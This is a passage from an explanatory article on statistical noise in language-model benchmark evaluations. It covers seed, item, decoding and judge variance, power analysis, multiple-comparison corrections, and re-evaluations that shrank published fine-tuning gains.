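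1. **Find independent sources.** Within each base, HCA looks for weighted sums of the benchmark scores that are statistically independent, which is a stronger condition than the zero correlation that PCA requires. Each sum represents a separate influence on the models, such as how much instruction data they received.
2. **Extract shared factors in order.** The first source should have the same relative weights on the benchmarks in every base, and these weights define the first factor. HCA removes that pattern from the second source's weights. What remains should again match across bases, and it defines the second factor. The third factor comes from repeating this step.
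3. **Try every order.** The first step does not reveal which source comes first, so HCA tries all the possibilities. With three sources and four bases there are 6⁴, or 1,296. It keeps the one with the lowest *inexactness*, a measure of how far the sources in the fitted model are from being independent.

The best fit came from Llama-3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B, with an inexactness of 0.04. Qwen2-7B fitted less well, so the researchers left it out. The first factor, which they call general problem-solving, follows BBH and MMLU-Pro. The second mostly follows IFEval, and the third is almost identical to the MATH score. The proposed chain runs from general problem-solving to instruction following and then to maths. The link from instruction following to maths has a weight of 0.27 and 0.31 for the two Llama models and 0.59 and 0.54 for the two Qwen models.

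The factor names are interpretations. The factor called instruction following gives IFEval a weight of 0.93 but also MATH a weight of 0.77. If training raised a model's MATH score by ten points and changed nothing else, this factor would rise by 7.7, and we would record a gain in instruction following.

### What the causal claim needs

The causal reading depends on several assumptions. The scores must be the same linear function of a few capabilities for every base. The capabilities must not influence one another in loops. The sources must be independent within each base and have different, non-normal distributions. The links must also vary enough between bases to reveal the order.

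Independence is especially doubtful because a careful developer may collect good data for both instruction following and maths when training the same model. The two sources would then be correlated, and part of the developer's influence could be mistaken for an effect of instruction following on maths. HCA tolerates some dependence, but its input doesn't include what each developer did.

Jin and colleagues tested the chain more directly by fine-tuning four base models on IFEval's own prompts, with answers written by GPT-4. One of the four, Gemma-2-9B, was not used to estimate the chain. If we treat the second factor as simply the IFEval score, the predicted gain on MATH is the gain on IFEval multiplied by the weight of the last link.

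| Base | IFEval before and after | Predicted MATH gain | Observed MATH gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 12% to 50% | 10 points | 0 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 33% to 50% | 10 points | 5 points |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 36% to 55% | 10 points | 3 points |
| Gemma-2-9B | 16% to 63% | No estimate | −1 point |

Jin and colleagues interpret their results as support for the link, partly because models that other people had tuned to follow instructions gained more on MATH. But those models may have had maths problems in their training data. In the experiment itself, the gains were smaller than the chain predicts, and two of the four base models did not improve. The experiment is also an imperfect test of the theory, because training on a benchmark's own prompts can raise its score without improving the underlying skill much.

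The same experiment shows no clear sign of the supposed trade-off between instruction following and MuSR. IFEval scores rose by 17 to 47 points, while MuSR changes ranged from −2 to +1. With about 700 MuSR items, the standard error of one score is nearly 2 points. Jin and colleagues also estimated that fine-tuning in general has a slightly positive effect on MuSR. The large drop that Hardy and colleagues found may therefore come from chat templates or the choice of base model, although their drop was in the MuSR-specific factor rather than the total score.

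The chain also depends on which models are included. When Jin and colleagues added two base models with three billion parameters, the first factor changed from general problem-solving to a trade-off between general reasoning and specialised skills. The link from instruction following to maths remained positive, which they take as evidence that it is stable. However, when they instead removed the badly tuned models, the link's weight was negative for the Llama models (−0.36 and −0.33) and positive for the Qwen models (+0.32 and +0.06). The inexactness also rose, to as much as 0.13.

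The researchers also applied HCA to three maths subjects in MMLU, an older set of exam questions. HCA placed college maths before elementary and high-school maths, an order the researchers call counterintuitive. An order that HCA recovers is best treated as a hypothesis to test in a training experiment.

### Related models and missing records

Statistical formulas usually assume independent observations, and the leaderboard's models are far from independent. Many are versions, merges or compressed copies of a few bases. Suppose that there are 4,000 models in 40 families of 100, and that two models from the same family have scores that correlate at 0.5. The average score is then only as precise as the average of this many independent models:

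**effective number = 4,000 / (1 + 99 × 0.5) = 79**

Merges complicate this further because one model can belong to several families. Hardy and colleagues include a contributor effect in their regression, which partly addresses the problem. Their factor analyses resample items but keep the models fixed, so the narrow error margins from those analyses do not account for how the models are related. If one popular base model has an unusual profile, hundreds of its versions can shape the factors.

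The records are incomplete too. Submitters supply much of the information about their models, and some models have no description or are no longer available. The records also don't show which examples each model was trained on, so an apparent effect of instruction tuning could come from other data that is usually used with it.

The models' age and size also limit the conclusions. The submissions end in March 2025, and Jin and colleagues' main causal analysis covers only base models with 7 to 14 billion weights. The relations between benchmarks have already changed once over the leaderboard's history. When Jin and colleagues grouped models by year of upload, the components were similar for 2022 and 2023, and for 2024 and 2025, but the two pairs were 0.26 to 0.34 apart. For versions of the smaller Qwen2.5-0.5B, the fitted relations between the first two factors and their benchmarks predicted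 less accurately than a simple average would have.

Public models are a good source of hypotheses about which benchmark scores rise and fall together, but a controlled comparison gives better evidence about a particular training method. Harada and colleagues assigned the training data for their 1,070 models themselves. If the same base model scores differently after training on two of their datasets, the difference can't be due to which developers chose each dataset.

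## How much scores move by chance

Chance affects scores even in a controlled comparison like that of Harada and colleagues. A condition's score would change if the benchmark had different items, if the model answered them again, or if the researchers trained the model with another seed. The score also depends on the checkpoint, prompt, software and judge they use. Reducing the variation from one of these sources often does nothing to reduce the variation from the others.

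### The sample of items

If a model answers a share *p* of *n* items correctly, the standard error of its score is

**standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)**

At 50% accuracy, the standard error of a score is √(0.25/500), or 2.2 percentage points, with 500 items and 9.1 points with 30. In the invented table, A leads D by eight points on maths, which is less than one standard error for a score on a 30-item test. Halving the standard error takes four times as many items. The formula assumes that the items are independent. If several questions concern the same passage, a model tends to get them all right or all wrong, and the true standard error is larger than the formula gives.

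Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, applies the formula to HumanEval, a programming test with 164 items. At 50% accuracy, one score has a standard error of about 4 points. If two models each answered their own set of 164 items, the standard error of the difference between their scores would be √2 times as large, or nearly 6 points. But the models being compared normally answer the same items, so an unusually hard selection lowers both scores and affects their difference less. Across more than 100,000 pairs of models on many benchmarks, Wang found that when each model answers each item once, the standard error of the difference is usually close to that of a single score, which for HumanEval is about 4 points.

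### Random decoding

A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It gives every possible next token a probability, and the software usually draws one at random. A setting called *temperature* controls how often the software picks less likely tokens. The same model can therefore get an item right on one attempt and wrong on the next. Wang splits the variance of a single answer accordingly:

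**total variance = variance between items + variance between attempts at the same item**

Suppose two models both score 50%. One always gets the same half of the items right, while the other has a 50% chance on every item. The total variance is 0.25 for both, so the item formula gives them the same standard error. The first model's variance comes entirely from differences between items, so its score never changes when it repeats the test, while the second model's comes entirely from decoding. The formula already includes the decoding noise of one attempt, so adding that noise separately would count it twice. Averaging *K* attempts per item divides only the decoding variance by *K*.

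*A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) tested models repeatedly on maths problems, changing only the decoding seed. The table gives the results for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B, a small reasoning model. AIME and AMC are American maths competitions, and MATH500 is a set of 500 problems. For the last column, we subtract the variance across seeds from the item formula's variance, then take the square root to convert the result back to points.

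| Benchmark | Items | Average score | Standard error by the item formula | Standard deviation across decoding seeds | Error due to the items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 28.7 | 8.3 | 4.8 | 6.7 |
| AMC 2023 | 40 | 71.5 | 7.1 | 3.9 | 6.0 |
| MATH500 | 500 | 84.9 | 1.6 | 0.3 | 1.6 |

Averaging ten seeds on AIME 2024 reduces the decoding noise from 4.8 points to 1.5, but it doesn't reduce the 6.7 points of noise from the choice of problems. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten seeds for tests this small. They report standard deviations of 5 to 15 points across seeds in their text, though none in their main results table exceeds 9.

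They also retested several versions of this model that developers had trained further with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers. Open-RS's developers had reported gains of 10% to 15%, but in the retest their three versions averaged 28.9%, 31.3% and 29.7% on AIME 2024, compared with 28.7% for the original model. Only DeepScaleR, at 37.0% on AIME 2024, had robust gains across benchmarks. The retest used the weights that each project released, so it does not show how much scores would change if the developers repeated the reinforcement learning.

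When two conditions are similar, most of the error from the choice of items cancels out in the difference between their scores, and decoding noise becomes the larger source of error. Wang compared two training runs from the same starting point on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repair tasks. The choice of items added about a sixth as much standard error to the difference as decoding did. Averaging 36 attempts per task would cut the total standard error to roughly a quarter of what it is with one attempt.

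Setting the temperature to zero, so that the software always picks the most likely token, removes only some of the variation. According to *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025), larger models can still give different answers at temperature zero, and reasoning models work best at temperatures of 0.6 to 1.0. Even when the answers repeat exactly, the underlying uncertainty remains. Suppose a model gives the right option on a multiple-choice item a probability of 51% and a wrong one 49%. It will get the item right every time at temperature zero, but a tiny change in its weights could make it get the item wrong every time.

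### The training seed

Error bars computed across test items estimate how much one trained model's score would vary with a different set of items. Retraining with a new seed produces different weights, which change the model's chance of answering each item correctly. We can't estimate the size of those changes from one trained model's answers, however many items it answers.

Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, measured the effect of the seed. They fine-tuned a *mixture of experts*, a model that uses only some of its weights for each token (here about 4 billion of about 35 billion), to reason in Greek. They trained one condition three times, changing only the seed that set the order of the examples and some of the starting weights. At temperature zero, the runs averaged 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 on 1,000 items covering maths, commonsense and logic, a standard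 deviation of 4.4 points and a range of 7.7.

That range was larger than every effect of data or method in the study. The largest effect was 6.9 points, compared with a standard deviation of 4.4 points for single runs. But the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of √2 × 4.4, or 6.2 points, so comparing one run of each condition could easily produce a 6.9-point gap by chance. This effect held up under repetition because the researchers had estimated it from 15 separately trained versions. The repeated runs overturned five other conclusions that the researchers had already written down.

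Three runs give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation, with a 95% interval of 2.3 to 27.7 points. Two runs were almost identical, so the low one may be an occasional failure rather than part of a regular spread. Its logic score was 35.6, compared with 56.2 and 54.0 for the others. If the average weights the three subjects equally, logic accounts for nearly all of the drop. The low run also left out the requested answer line on 41% of items, compared with 10% and 3% for the others.

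In one reported case, changing the seed cut the share of true statements that a model labelled "true" from 84.7% to 17.3%, because the model answered "unknown" instead. The researchers interpret this as a change in answering habits rather than in capability. Such a shift would not average out over more items, because it pushes many answers in the same direction.

All three runs reasoned in Greek, and the length of their reasoning ranged from 132 to 152 words. Relative to its average, length varied slightly more across the runs than accuracy did. It was still a more dependable measure because fine-tuning reduced it so much, from a median of about 1,010 words in the base model to about 150.

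We can combine the three sources for *R* training runs, *n* items and *K* attempts per item in each run:

**variance of a condition's average = training variance / R + item variance / n + decoding variance / (n × K × R)**

Kirouane and Petrocheilos give a margin of error of ±3.4 points for a sample of 1,000 items. If this is a 95% margin, the standard error from item sampling is 1.7 points. With a standard deviation of 4.4 points between training runs, the total error for one run is √(4.4² + 1.7²), or 4.7 points. Using ten times as many items would reduce it only to 4.4, while averaging three runs on the original 1,000 items would reduce it to 3.1.

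Chance in training also affects safety scores. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned two models on two general instruction datasets, using five seeds for each combination. They measured the share of 440 harmful requests that each model fulfilled. After four passes through one dataset, a Llama model with one billion weights scored between 0.73 and 0.82, depending on the seed. This was the widest range, and it seems to include decoding noise because the temperature was 0.7.

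Fine-tuning made the models substantially more harmful in every combination, so that conclusion holds despite the noise. But a researcher who trained one model on each of two datasets could mistake a chance gap of nine points for an effect of the data. Fraser and colleagues also tested individual models repeatedly and found that scores generally varied more after fine-tuning than before, so the noise measured on a base model is not a reliable estimate of the noise in its fine-tuned versions.

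*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) used three seeds to study 32 cognitive biases, such as giving a different answer when only the wording changes. Bias scores varied slightly more across seeds than scores on MMLU's exam questions. This does not necessarily mean that biases are less stable, because the bias scale runs from −1 to +1, twice the width of an accuracy scale. Some biases were near zero with one seed and much larger with another. Averages over the three seeds correlated at 0.49 and 0.59 with the scores of the original fine-tuned models, which suggests that averaging recovers part of a stable pattern.

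Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024) compared training noise with item noise on 13 benchmarks in *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*. They trained ten models from scratch, with seven billion weights each, changing only the seed for the initial weights. They noted that the standard deviation across seeds was generally well below the 95% margin from items. That margin is 1.96 times the standard error, so we need to divide it by 1.96 for a fair comparison.

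| Benchmark | Items | Standard error from items | Standard deviation across seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| COPA | 100 | 4.2 | 2.15 |
| HumanEval | 164 | 2.0 | 1.11 |
| BBH | 6,511 | 0.55 | 0.87 |
| HellaSwag | 10,042 | 0.47 | 0.21 |
| MMLU | 14,042 | 0.37 | 0.57 |

On this basis, seed noise was larger than item noise on five of the 13 benchmarks, including BBH and MMLU. Large benchmarks can therefore have very small error bars that leave out most of the uncertainty about a training method. The exact figures are of limited use for fine-tuning today because they come from models trained from scratch on 210 billion tokens, and several of those models scored close to chance on MMLU.

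### The choice of checkpoint

Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, during training. *Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) found that scores on ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, had a range of 1.7 points among the last 30 checkpoints of models with one billion weights. If a developer reported the best score of the 30, it would be about 0.85 points (half the range) above their average. Choosing the checkpoint in advance, or by its score on separate questions, avoids this bias.

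Averaging the scores of several late checkpoints reduces the noise. In Wang's comparison of two training runs, averaging over five consecutive checkpoints raised the ratio of the score difference to its standard error from 1.7 to 3.5.

Checkpoints also show which benchmarks are noisy, with little extra compute. Heineman and colleagues trained ten models with different initial weights and ten with different data orders. Benchmarks that varied more among the last checkpoints of one run also tended to vary more across these models, with an R² of 0.82 for initial weights and 0.86 for data order. This is a correlation across benchmarks, so it does not mean that scores vary by the same amount between checkpoints as between models. All the checkpoints in a run share the effects of chance from earlier in that run, so in a failed run like the one with Greek, the last few could have similar scores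 that are all several points too low.

### The prompt, the harness and the judge

A *harness* is the software that gives a model the test items, collects its answers and, for agents, supplies the tools. Results can depend on the harness and even on the hardware. Hochlehnert and colleagues tested the same models on five computing clusters, and one model's AIME 2024 scores, averaged over decoding seeds, differed by up to 8 points. If each score averaged ten seeds with a standard deviation of 6 points, chance alone would produce a range of about 4 points across the five clusters, so hardware may explain only part of the gap.

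*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) uses generalizability theory to estimate the error from prompts and judges. On AILuminate, a safety benchmark, three language-model judges scored 141 replies. Differences in the judges' overall strictness accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the estimated score, and their disagreements about particular replies accounted for another 16.7%. Prompt wording accounted for less than 0.5%.

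On MMLU, which is scored with an answer key instead of a judge, all the effects of prompt wording together contributed 2.7%. That figure excludes a faulty prompt that lacked an instruction to answer with a letter, so many replies were cut off before they reached an answer. Counting those replies as wrong would have raised the prompts' share to 70%.

Adding items makes this kind of error harder to notice. Messing used data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose the better of two replies, to simulate evaluations. When one judge using one prompt scored 2,000 comparisons, the usual 95% intervals contained the average result over all the judges and prompts only 78% of the time. The extra comparisons narrowed the interval around that judge's result, which could differ from the average.

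A judge that is equally strict with every condition does not change how the conditions rank. Messing's main analysis has no separate term for judges that treat the tested models differently, so the 43.8% applies mainly to absolute scores.

Messing's analysis of Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests agents on 89 tasks, is more relevant to rankings. It compares 17 models under six harnesses and estimates that the interaction between model and harness has a standard deviation of 3.5 points. The leaderboard's published intervals reflect only variation between repeated attempts at the same tasks, and they do not overlap for four of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models. When Messing also included variation from the choice of tasks and harness, the intervals overlapped for all 16 pairs.

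Researchers can prevent accidental differences by using the same harness and prompt for every condition. To find out whether the ranking depends on that choice, they have to repeat the test with at least one other harness or prompt.

### How noise can look like a benchmark-specific effect

Some benchmarks are noisier than others partly because they have fewer items. When a new seed changes scattered answers in both directions, the changes average out over thousands of items. Noise also depends on the format. Across seeds, the MMLU scores of the models trained by Madaan and colleagues had a standard deviation of 0.57 points in the usual format, where a model picks a letter, and 0.22 points when the researchers compared the probabilities of the answer texts for the same questions.

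Suppose several conditions have a standard deviation of 2 points on the general axis, every benchmark has a loading of +1, and there are no benchmark-specific effects. Two benchmarks with 0.5 points of noise each would correlate at 4/4.25, or 0.94. Either would correlate at only 0.36 with a third benchmark that has 5 points of noise. With one run per condition, factor analysis would give the third benchmark a low loading, and a variance decomposition would count its noise as interaction. Either result could suggest that the third benchmark measures a separate skill, even though it measures the same capability with more noise.

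Repeated runs reveal most of this noise, but luck in the choice of items is harder to detect. If a condition's training happens to suit the 30 problems on a test, it will probably suit them again after retraining. The researchers need new problems of the same kind to test whether the advantage extends beyond those 30.

AIME publishes new problems every year, so a gain on one year's test can be checked against another's. FastCuRL, another version of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B trained with reinforcement learning, gained 7.6 points on AIME 2024 and 4.7 on AIME 2025. Hochlehnert and colleagues interpret the smaller gain on the newer problems as a sign of overfitting. But the gains differ by only 2.9 points, and the standard error of that difference from decoding noise alone is also 2.9 points, even with ten seeds per score. The choice of problems adds more uncertainty, so these results are weak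 evidence that FastCuRL's gain is specific to the 2024 test.

A benchmark with little noise can still be poor at separating conditions. In Heineman and colleagues' data, HellaSwag scores were steady, but the models' scores were close together, so the researchers divided the spread between models by the noise. Across benchmarks, this ratio correlated at 0.79 with how reliably small models ranked 25 training datasets in the same order as larger models did. Neither the spread nor the noise predicted this on its own.

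Published reliability figures also depend on how much the tested models differ. *DERELAB* (2026) tests whether models can revise conclusions when they meet exceptions to a rule. Eight models each answered 20 separate random sets of items, and about 95% of the variance in scores was stable across sets. If fine-tuned versions of one model had a tenth as much stable variance and the same noise, the stable share would fall to about 65%.

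## When to believe a small difference between conditions

In the invented table, A leads B by two points on maths and leads D by eight. Until now we have assumed that these scores contain no noise. Suppose instead that each score is the average of three training runs, and that runs of the same condition have a standard deviation of 2 points on every benchmark. The standard error of the difference between two conditions is then

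**√(2²/3 + 2²/3) = 1.63 points**

A leads B by 1.2 standard errors and D by 4.9. The researchers estimate the run-to-run standard deviation from 12 runs, which leaves 8 degrees of freedom, so a lead must exceed 2.31 standard errors, or 3.8 points, to be significant at the 5% level. If they knew the standard deviation exactly, the threshold would be 1.96 standard errors. A's lead over D is well above either threshold. Its lead over B has a 95% interval from −1.8 to 5.8 points, so the scores don't show which of the two is better at maths.

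### Comparing answers to the same items

Fine-tuned versions of one base model tend to get the same items right, and a comparison can use this to reduce noise. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends subtracting one model's score from the other's on every item and working with the differences:

**paired standard error = √(variance of the item differences / number of items)**

Suppose one run of A and one run of B answer the same 500 items and score 54% and 52%. Both are right on 230 items and both are wrong on 200. A alone is right on 40, and B alone on 30. The difference is zero on 430 items, +1 on 40 and −1 on 30, which gives a variance of 0.14 and a standard error of √(0.14/500), or 1.7 points. If the two models had answered separate sets of 500 items, the standard error would be 3.2 points. Pairing has therefore raised A's lead from 0.6 to 1.2 standard errors at no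 cost. The same result follows from the two models' own standard errors and the correlation *r* between their item scores, which is 0.72 here:

**paired standard error = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 × r × SE_A × SE_B)**

Miller and Wang both recommend pairing as a general practice. Pairing removes variation from item difficulty, which affects both scores, but not from luck in training, which differs between runs. Suppose researchers train one condition twice and the two models get different results on 14% of 10,000 items. The paired standard error is below 0.4 points, but the gap between two such runs has a standard deviation of 2.8 points, so about 80% of these comparisons would be significant. A significant result would correctly show that the two models differ, but it wouldn't be evidence of a difference between methods, because both models were trained the same way.

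To compare methods, researchers need to calculate one score per run and treat the runs as the observations, as in the calculation that gave 1.63. The standard error from that calculation accounts for variation between runs on the same items. A claim about maths problems in general also has to account for the choice of items.

Standard errors also need to account for items that belong together. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, and Miller found that accounting for the shared passages tripled the standard error. Repeated answers to one question also form a group. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing evaluation results, handles both cases by resampling whole groups instead of single answers.

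### How many runs a difference needs

A study's *power* is the probability that it will detect a true difference of a given size. For 5% significance and 90% power, the number of runs per condition is

**2 × (1.96 + 1.28)² × variance / difference² ≈ 21 × variance / difference²**

The variance is that of single runs. Halving the difference quadruples the number of runs.

| Run-to-run standard deviation | To detect 1 point | 2 points | 3 points | 5 points |
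|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 48 | 12 | 6 | 2 |
| 2 | 84 | 21 | 10 | 4 |
| 4.4 | 407 | 102 | 46 | 17 |

The smallest numbers in the table are slightly too low because the formula treats the standard deviation as known. Detecting a true difference of two points between A and B would take 21 runs of each.

The last row uses the standard deviation that Kirouane and Petrocheilos measured for their Greek model. They calculated that they would need about 11 runs per condition to detect an effect of 6.3 points and about 40 to detect one of 3.2, and they did not have the resources for either. Detecting an effect of two points would take 28 runs if the standard deviation were at the low end of its 95% interval, and about 4,000 if it were at the high end.

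*What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning for language models, says that with a standard deviation of about 5 points, 16 runs are needed to detect a five-point gain and about 99 to detect a two-point gain. These figures correspond to 80% power, for which the multiplier is about 16 instead of 21.

The formula also assumes that scores are roughly normally distributed, which isn't true when some runs fail completely. *RLDISCOVER* (2026), which uses a language model to design learning algorithms for games and simulated robots, reports a task on which a run either succeeds with a score near −130 or fails with exactly −200. One algorithm averaged −178.6 over three runs, two of which had failed, and −144.9 over ten runs. In such cases the share of failed runs is more informative than the average.

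Researchers can sometimes get repetition without retraining every condition. If several conditions share a feature, such as an extra training phase, researchers can compare all the versions that have it with all those that don't. Kirouane and Petrocheilos compared 15 versions this way and got p = 0.0008.

The number of items needs planning too. In Miller's example, detecting a three-point difference between two fixed models with 80% power takes about 969 items. In a second example, with 198 items and one answer to each, the smallest detectable difference is 13.2 points. Ten answers per item lower it to 7.5 points.

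A study with too few runs also exaggerates the effects it finds. If A's true lead over B is two points, a study with three runs per condition will find a significant lead only about one time in five, because the observed lead has to be well above two points to be significant. The significant leads will average more than four points.

### Choosing a winner

Suppose six identical conditions each have one run, and the standard deviation between runs is 1.5 points. The expected gap between the highest and lowest scores is 2.53 standard deviations, or 3.8 points, which is large enough to make some conditions look good and others look bad.

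The usual test also finds false differences too often if researchers choose the best and worst conditions after seeing the scores. For two conditions chosen in advance, the threshold is 1.96 × √2 × 1.5, or 4.2 points. The best and worst of six identical conditions differ by more than that in about 37% of studies. Tukey's range test accounts for this selection and raises the threshold to 6.0 points.

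Testing several benchmarks increases the chance of a false positive. Four conditions form six pairs, so the invented table contains 24 comparisons across its four benchmarks. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of comparisons, which gives 0.05/24, or 0.0021. With three runs per condition, A's lead over D on maths is still significant after the correction (p = 0.0012), but its six-point lead over C is not (p = 0.006).

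The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict because it limits the expected share of false positives among the accepted results, rather than the chance of any false positive. It ranks the 24 p-values from smallest to largest and compares each with 0.05 × rank / 24. It would accept all 12 differences of six or eight points and none of the smaller ones. It may suit a first search for promising conditions, while Bonferroni suits a final claim about a particular one. Naming one or two comparisons before training starts sacrifices less statistical power than either correction.

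Some studies compare averages without a statistical test. Even if a change to a method has no effect, the changed method's average will be higher than the baseline's about half the time. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes earlier work on Atari games in which comparing averages of five runs per task gave a false-positive rate above 50%. Several widely cited improvements vanished or reversed when that work took uncertainty into account.

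Selection also inflates the winner's own score. The best of the six identical conditions will score 1.9 points above their common average, and we should expect it to lose those 1.9 points on retraining. In *RLDISCOVER*, the researchers reran algorithms they had picked as the best of many candidates and reported the new scores, which were slightly worse on 7 of 9 tasks. Researchers who fine-tune language models can do the same by retraining the winner with new seeds and excluding the winning run from its average.

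### Shrinkage

A hierarchical model corrects all the scores at once. It treats the conditions as draws from a common distribution and moves each observed average towards the overall mean:

**adjusted score = overall mean + B × (observed average − overall mean)**

**B = variance between conditions / (variance between conditions + run variance / number of runs)**

The maths scores in the invented table have a variance of 13.3. With three runs per condition, noise accounts for 4/3, or 1.3, which leaves 12 for real differences and gives B = 12/13.3 = 0.9. A's score moves from 54 to 53.6 and D's from 46 to 46.4, so the gap between them shrinks from 8 points to 7.2. If the same scores came from single runs, B would be 0.7 and the gap would be 5.6 points. For the six identical conditions, the variance of the scores is about what noise alone would produce, so B is close to zero and the 3.8-point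 gap nearly disappears.

Shrinkage can change the ranking when some conditions have more runs than others. Suppose the overall mean is 50, and the variance is 4 between conditions and 4 between runs of the same condition. A condition that averages 55 from one run moves to 52.5, while a condition that averages 54 from nine runs moves only to 53.6 and now ranks higher.

If the model's assumptions hold, the highest adjusted score needs no further correction for being picked as the highest. But B depends on the variance between conditions, which is hard to estimate from only four or six conditions. The method can also pull the score of a truly exceptional condition too far towards the others.

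### Winning on most benchmarks

A small lead can be due to chance even if it appears on most of the benchmarks. If two conditions are equally good and the benchmarks are independent, each benchmark is a coin toss. The probability that one particular condition wins at least 8 of 10 is (45 + 10 + 1)/1,024, or 0.055. Either condition could have been the winner, so this doubles to p = 0.11. A condition needs at least nine wins out of ten to reach the 5% level.

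Benchmark scores from the same run are not independent, because a lucky run can raise all of them. Suppose researchers compare two identical conditions on ten benchmarks, and half the noise variance in each score comes from luck shared across the whole run. Every number of wins from 0 to 10 is then equally likely, so one of the two conditions will win at least eight benchmarks in 6 of 11 cases (55%) and all ten in 2 of 11 (18%). To test for a consistent lead, researchers can average each run's scores over the benchmarks and then compare the runs' averages.

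Counting how many benchmarks each model wins also ignores the size of each win. In a hypothetical example from Miller, a model called Dreadnought beats one called Galleon on two of three benchmarks, but the only statistically significant difference is Galleon's lead on the third, which has 5,000 items.

A test flaw that affects every model can also produce a consistent result. Kirouane and Petrocheilos saw a three-point loss on commonsense questions in all 12 of their fine-tuned versions, but the loss became a 1.7-point gain when they constrained the answer format.

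### Gaps that are not significant

A non-significant gap may mean that two conditions are equal, or that the study is too small to tell them apart. The interval for A's lead over B includes zero, but it also includes a lead of five points, which would matter to most developers.

Kirouane and Petrocheilos compared training on examples selected for their reasoning structure with training on the same number drawn at random. The average scores were 69.5 with selection and 69.0 without, and they concluded that data selection does nothing. If each score came from one run with the 4.4-point standard deviation they measured elsewhere, the 95% interval for the benefit of selection would run from −11.7 to +12.7 points. The result is only weak evidence against their prediction of a gain above two points.

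An *equivalence test* can provide positive evidence that two conditions are about equal. Researchers first choose a margin, which is the largest difference they would ignore, such as Gringras's two points for scaffolds. They then run two tests, which for a two-point margin check whether the true difference is above −2 and whether it is below +2. If both tests are significant at the 5% level, researchers can conclude that the conditions are equivalent within the margin. This happens exactly when the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies between those two limits.

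For A and B, the 90% interval runs from −1.0 to 5.0 points. With a margin of three points, the researchers can conclude neither that the conditions differ nor that they are equivalent. If the researchers trained each condition 20 times and found a gap of half a point, the interval would run from −0.6 to 1.6, and they could call the conditions equivalent within two points.

Showing that two conditions are equivalent within a margin takes about as many runs as detecting a difference the size of that margin. With a standard deviation of 2 points and a margin of 2 points, two truly equal conditions need 22 runs each for 90% power. With enough runs, a difference can be statistically significant and still fall within the margin, which means it is real but too small to matter.

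### Published gains that shrank on re-evaluation

Several fine-tuning gains published in 2025 and 2026 shrank or disappeared when other researchers checked them. Chance was one cause. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that STILL-3 and Light-R1, like the Open-RS models, showed no significant improvement after reinforcement learning. STILL-3 came close, scoring 6.0 points above its starting model on AIME 2024, which is 2.6 standard errors if decoding is the only source of noise. But this was one of 54 comparisons between nine such models and their shared starting point, and STILL-3 gained only 1.7 points on AIME 2025. DeepScaleR's gains of 8.3 points on AIME 2024 and 8.0 on AIME 2025 are much better evidence of improvement.

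Other gains held up. Reinforcement learning raised one base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, from 64.3% to 79.4% on MATH500, although the developer's instruction-tuned version scored 82.9%. OpenThinker, which was trained on a larger model's worked solutions, scored 30.5% on AIME 2024 and 26.0% on AIME 2025, compared with 12.3% and 7.3% for its starting model.

#### Baselines measured too low

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, reported that Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points on MATH500 from reinforcement learning with random rewards and 29.1 points with rewards for correct answers. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu questioned these gains in a critique of seven papers. The starting model scored 49.4% in the original study but 64.3% in Hochlehnert and colleagues' evaluation. If the scores after training are right, measuring from the higher baseline reduces the gains to 6.5 points for random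 rewards and 14.2 points for correct-answer rewards. Graphcore Research's summary of the study, also titled *Spurious Rewards*, notes that the correction does not account for the whole gain.

The critics had not tested the trained models themselves. A commenter on *Incorrect baseline evaluations call into question recent LLM …*, the forum version of the critique, pointed out that a better test setup might raise the scores before and after training by the same 15 points. The critics agreed that testing every model on one setup would be ideal, but said that to their knowledge the papers had not released the trained weights. The commenter then suggested a milder conclusion, that the papers provide insufficient evidence for their claims.

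*Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a later paper by the Spurious Rewards team, reports that a meaningless prompt raised the same model's MATH500 score by 19.4 points over the default prompt, without any training. Much of the gain from random rewards may therefore require no new mathematical ability. The 7.7-point advantage of correct rewards over random ones does not depend on the baseline, because it compares two trained models.

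#### Baselines trained badly

A baseline can also be weak because of an error in its training. Reasoning models are normally trained with supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions, followed by reinforcement learning. Mixed-policy methods, such as LUFFY (*Learning to Reason under Off-Policy Guidance*, 2025), merge the two stages. *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (Limozin, Durech and colleagues, 2026) traced the reported advantage of these methods to faulty baselines.

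The main bug was in DeepSpeed, a widely used training library that can process each batch of examples in several parts. In one memory-saving mode, only the first part affected the update to the weights. A second bug, in the OpenRLHF library, gave some tokens too much weight and others too little. Fixing both raised the baseline's average on six benchmarks from 48.3 to 54.0, matching the result from an independent library. The mixed-policy methods ran on software without the main bug, so it lowered only the baseline's score.

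The next table compares the corrected baselines with five mixed-policy methods, all starting from Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The corrected scores are averages of three runs, and the retrained ones come from one run each.

| Method | Six maths benchmarks | Three science and general-knowledge benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning, corrected | 52.2 | 52.4 |
| Supervised, then reinforcement learning, corrected | 57.0 | 59.9 |
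| SRFT, as published | 53.2 | 62.5 |
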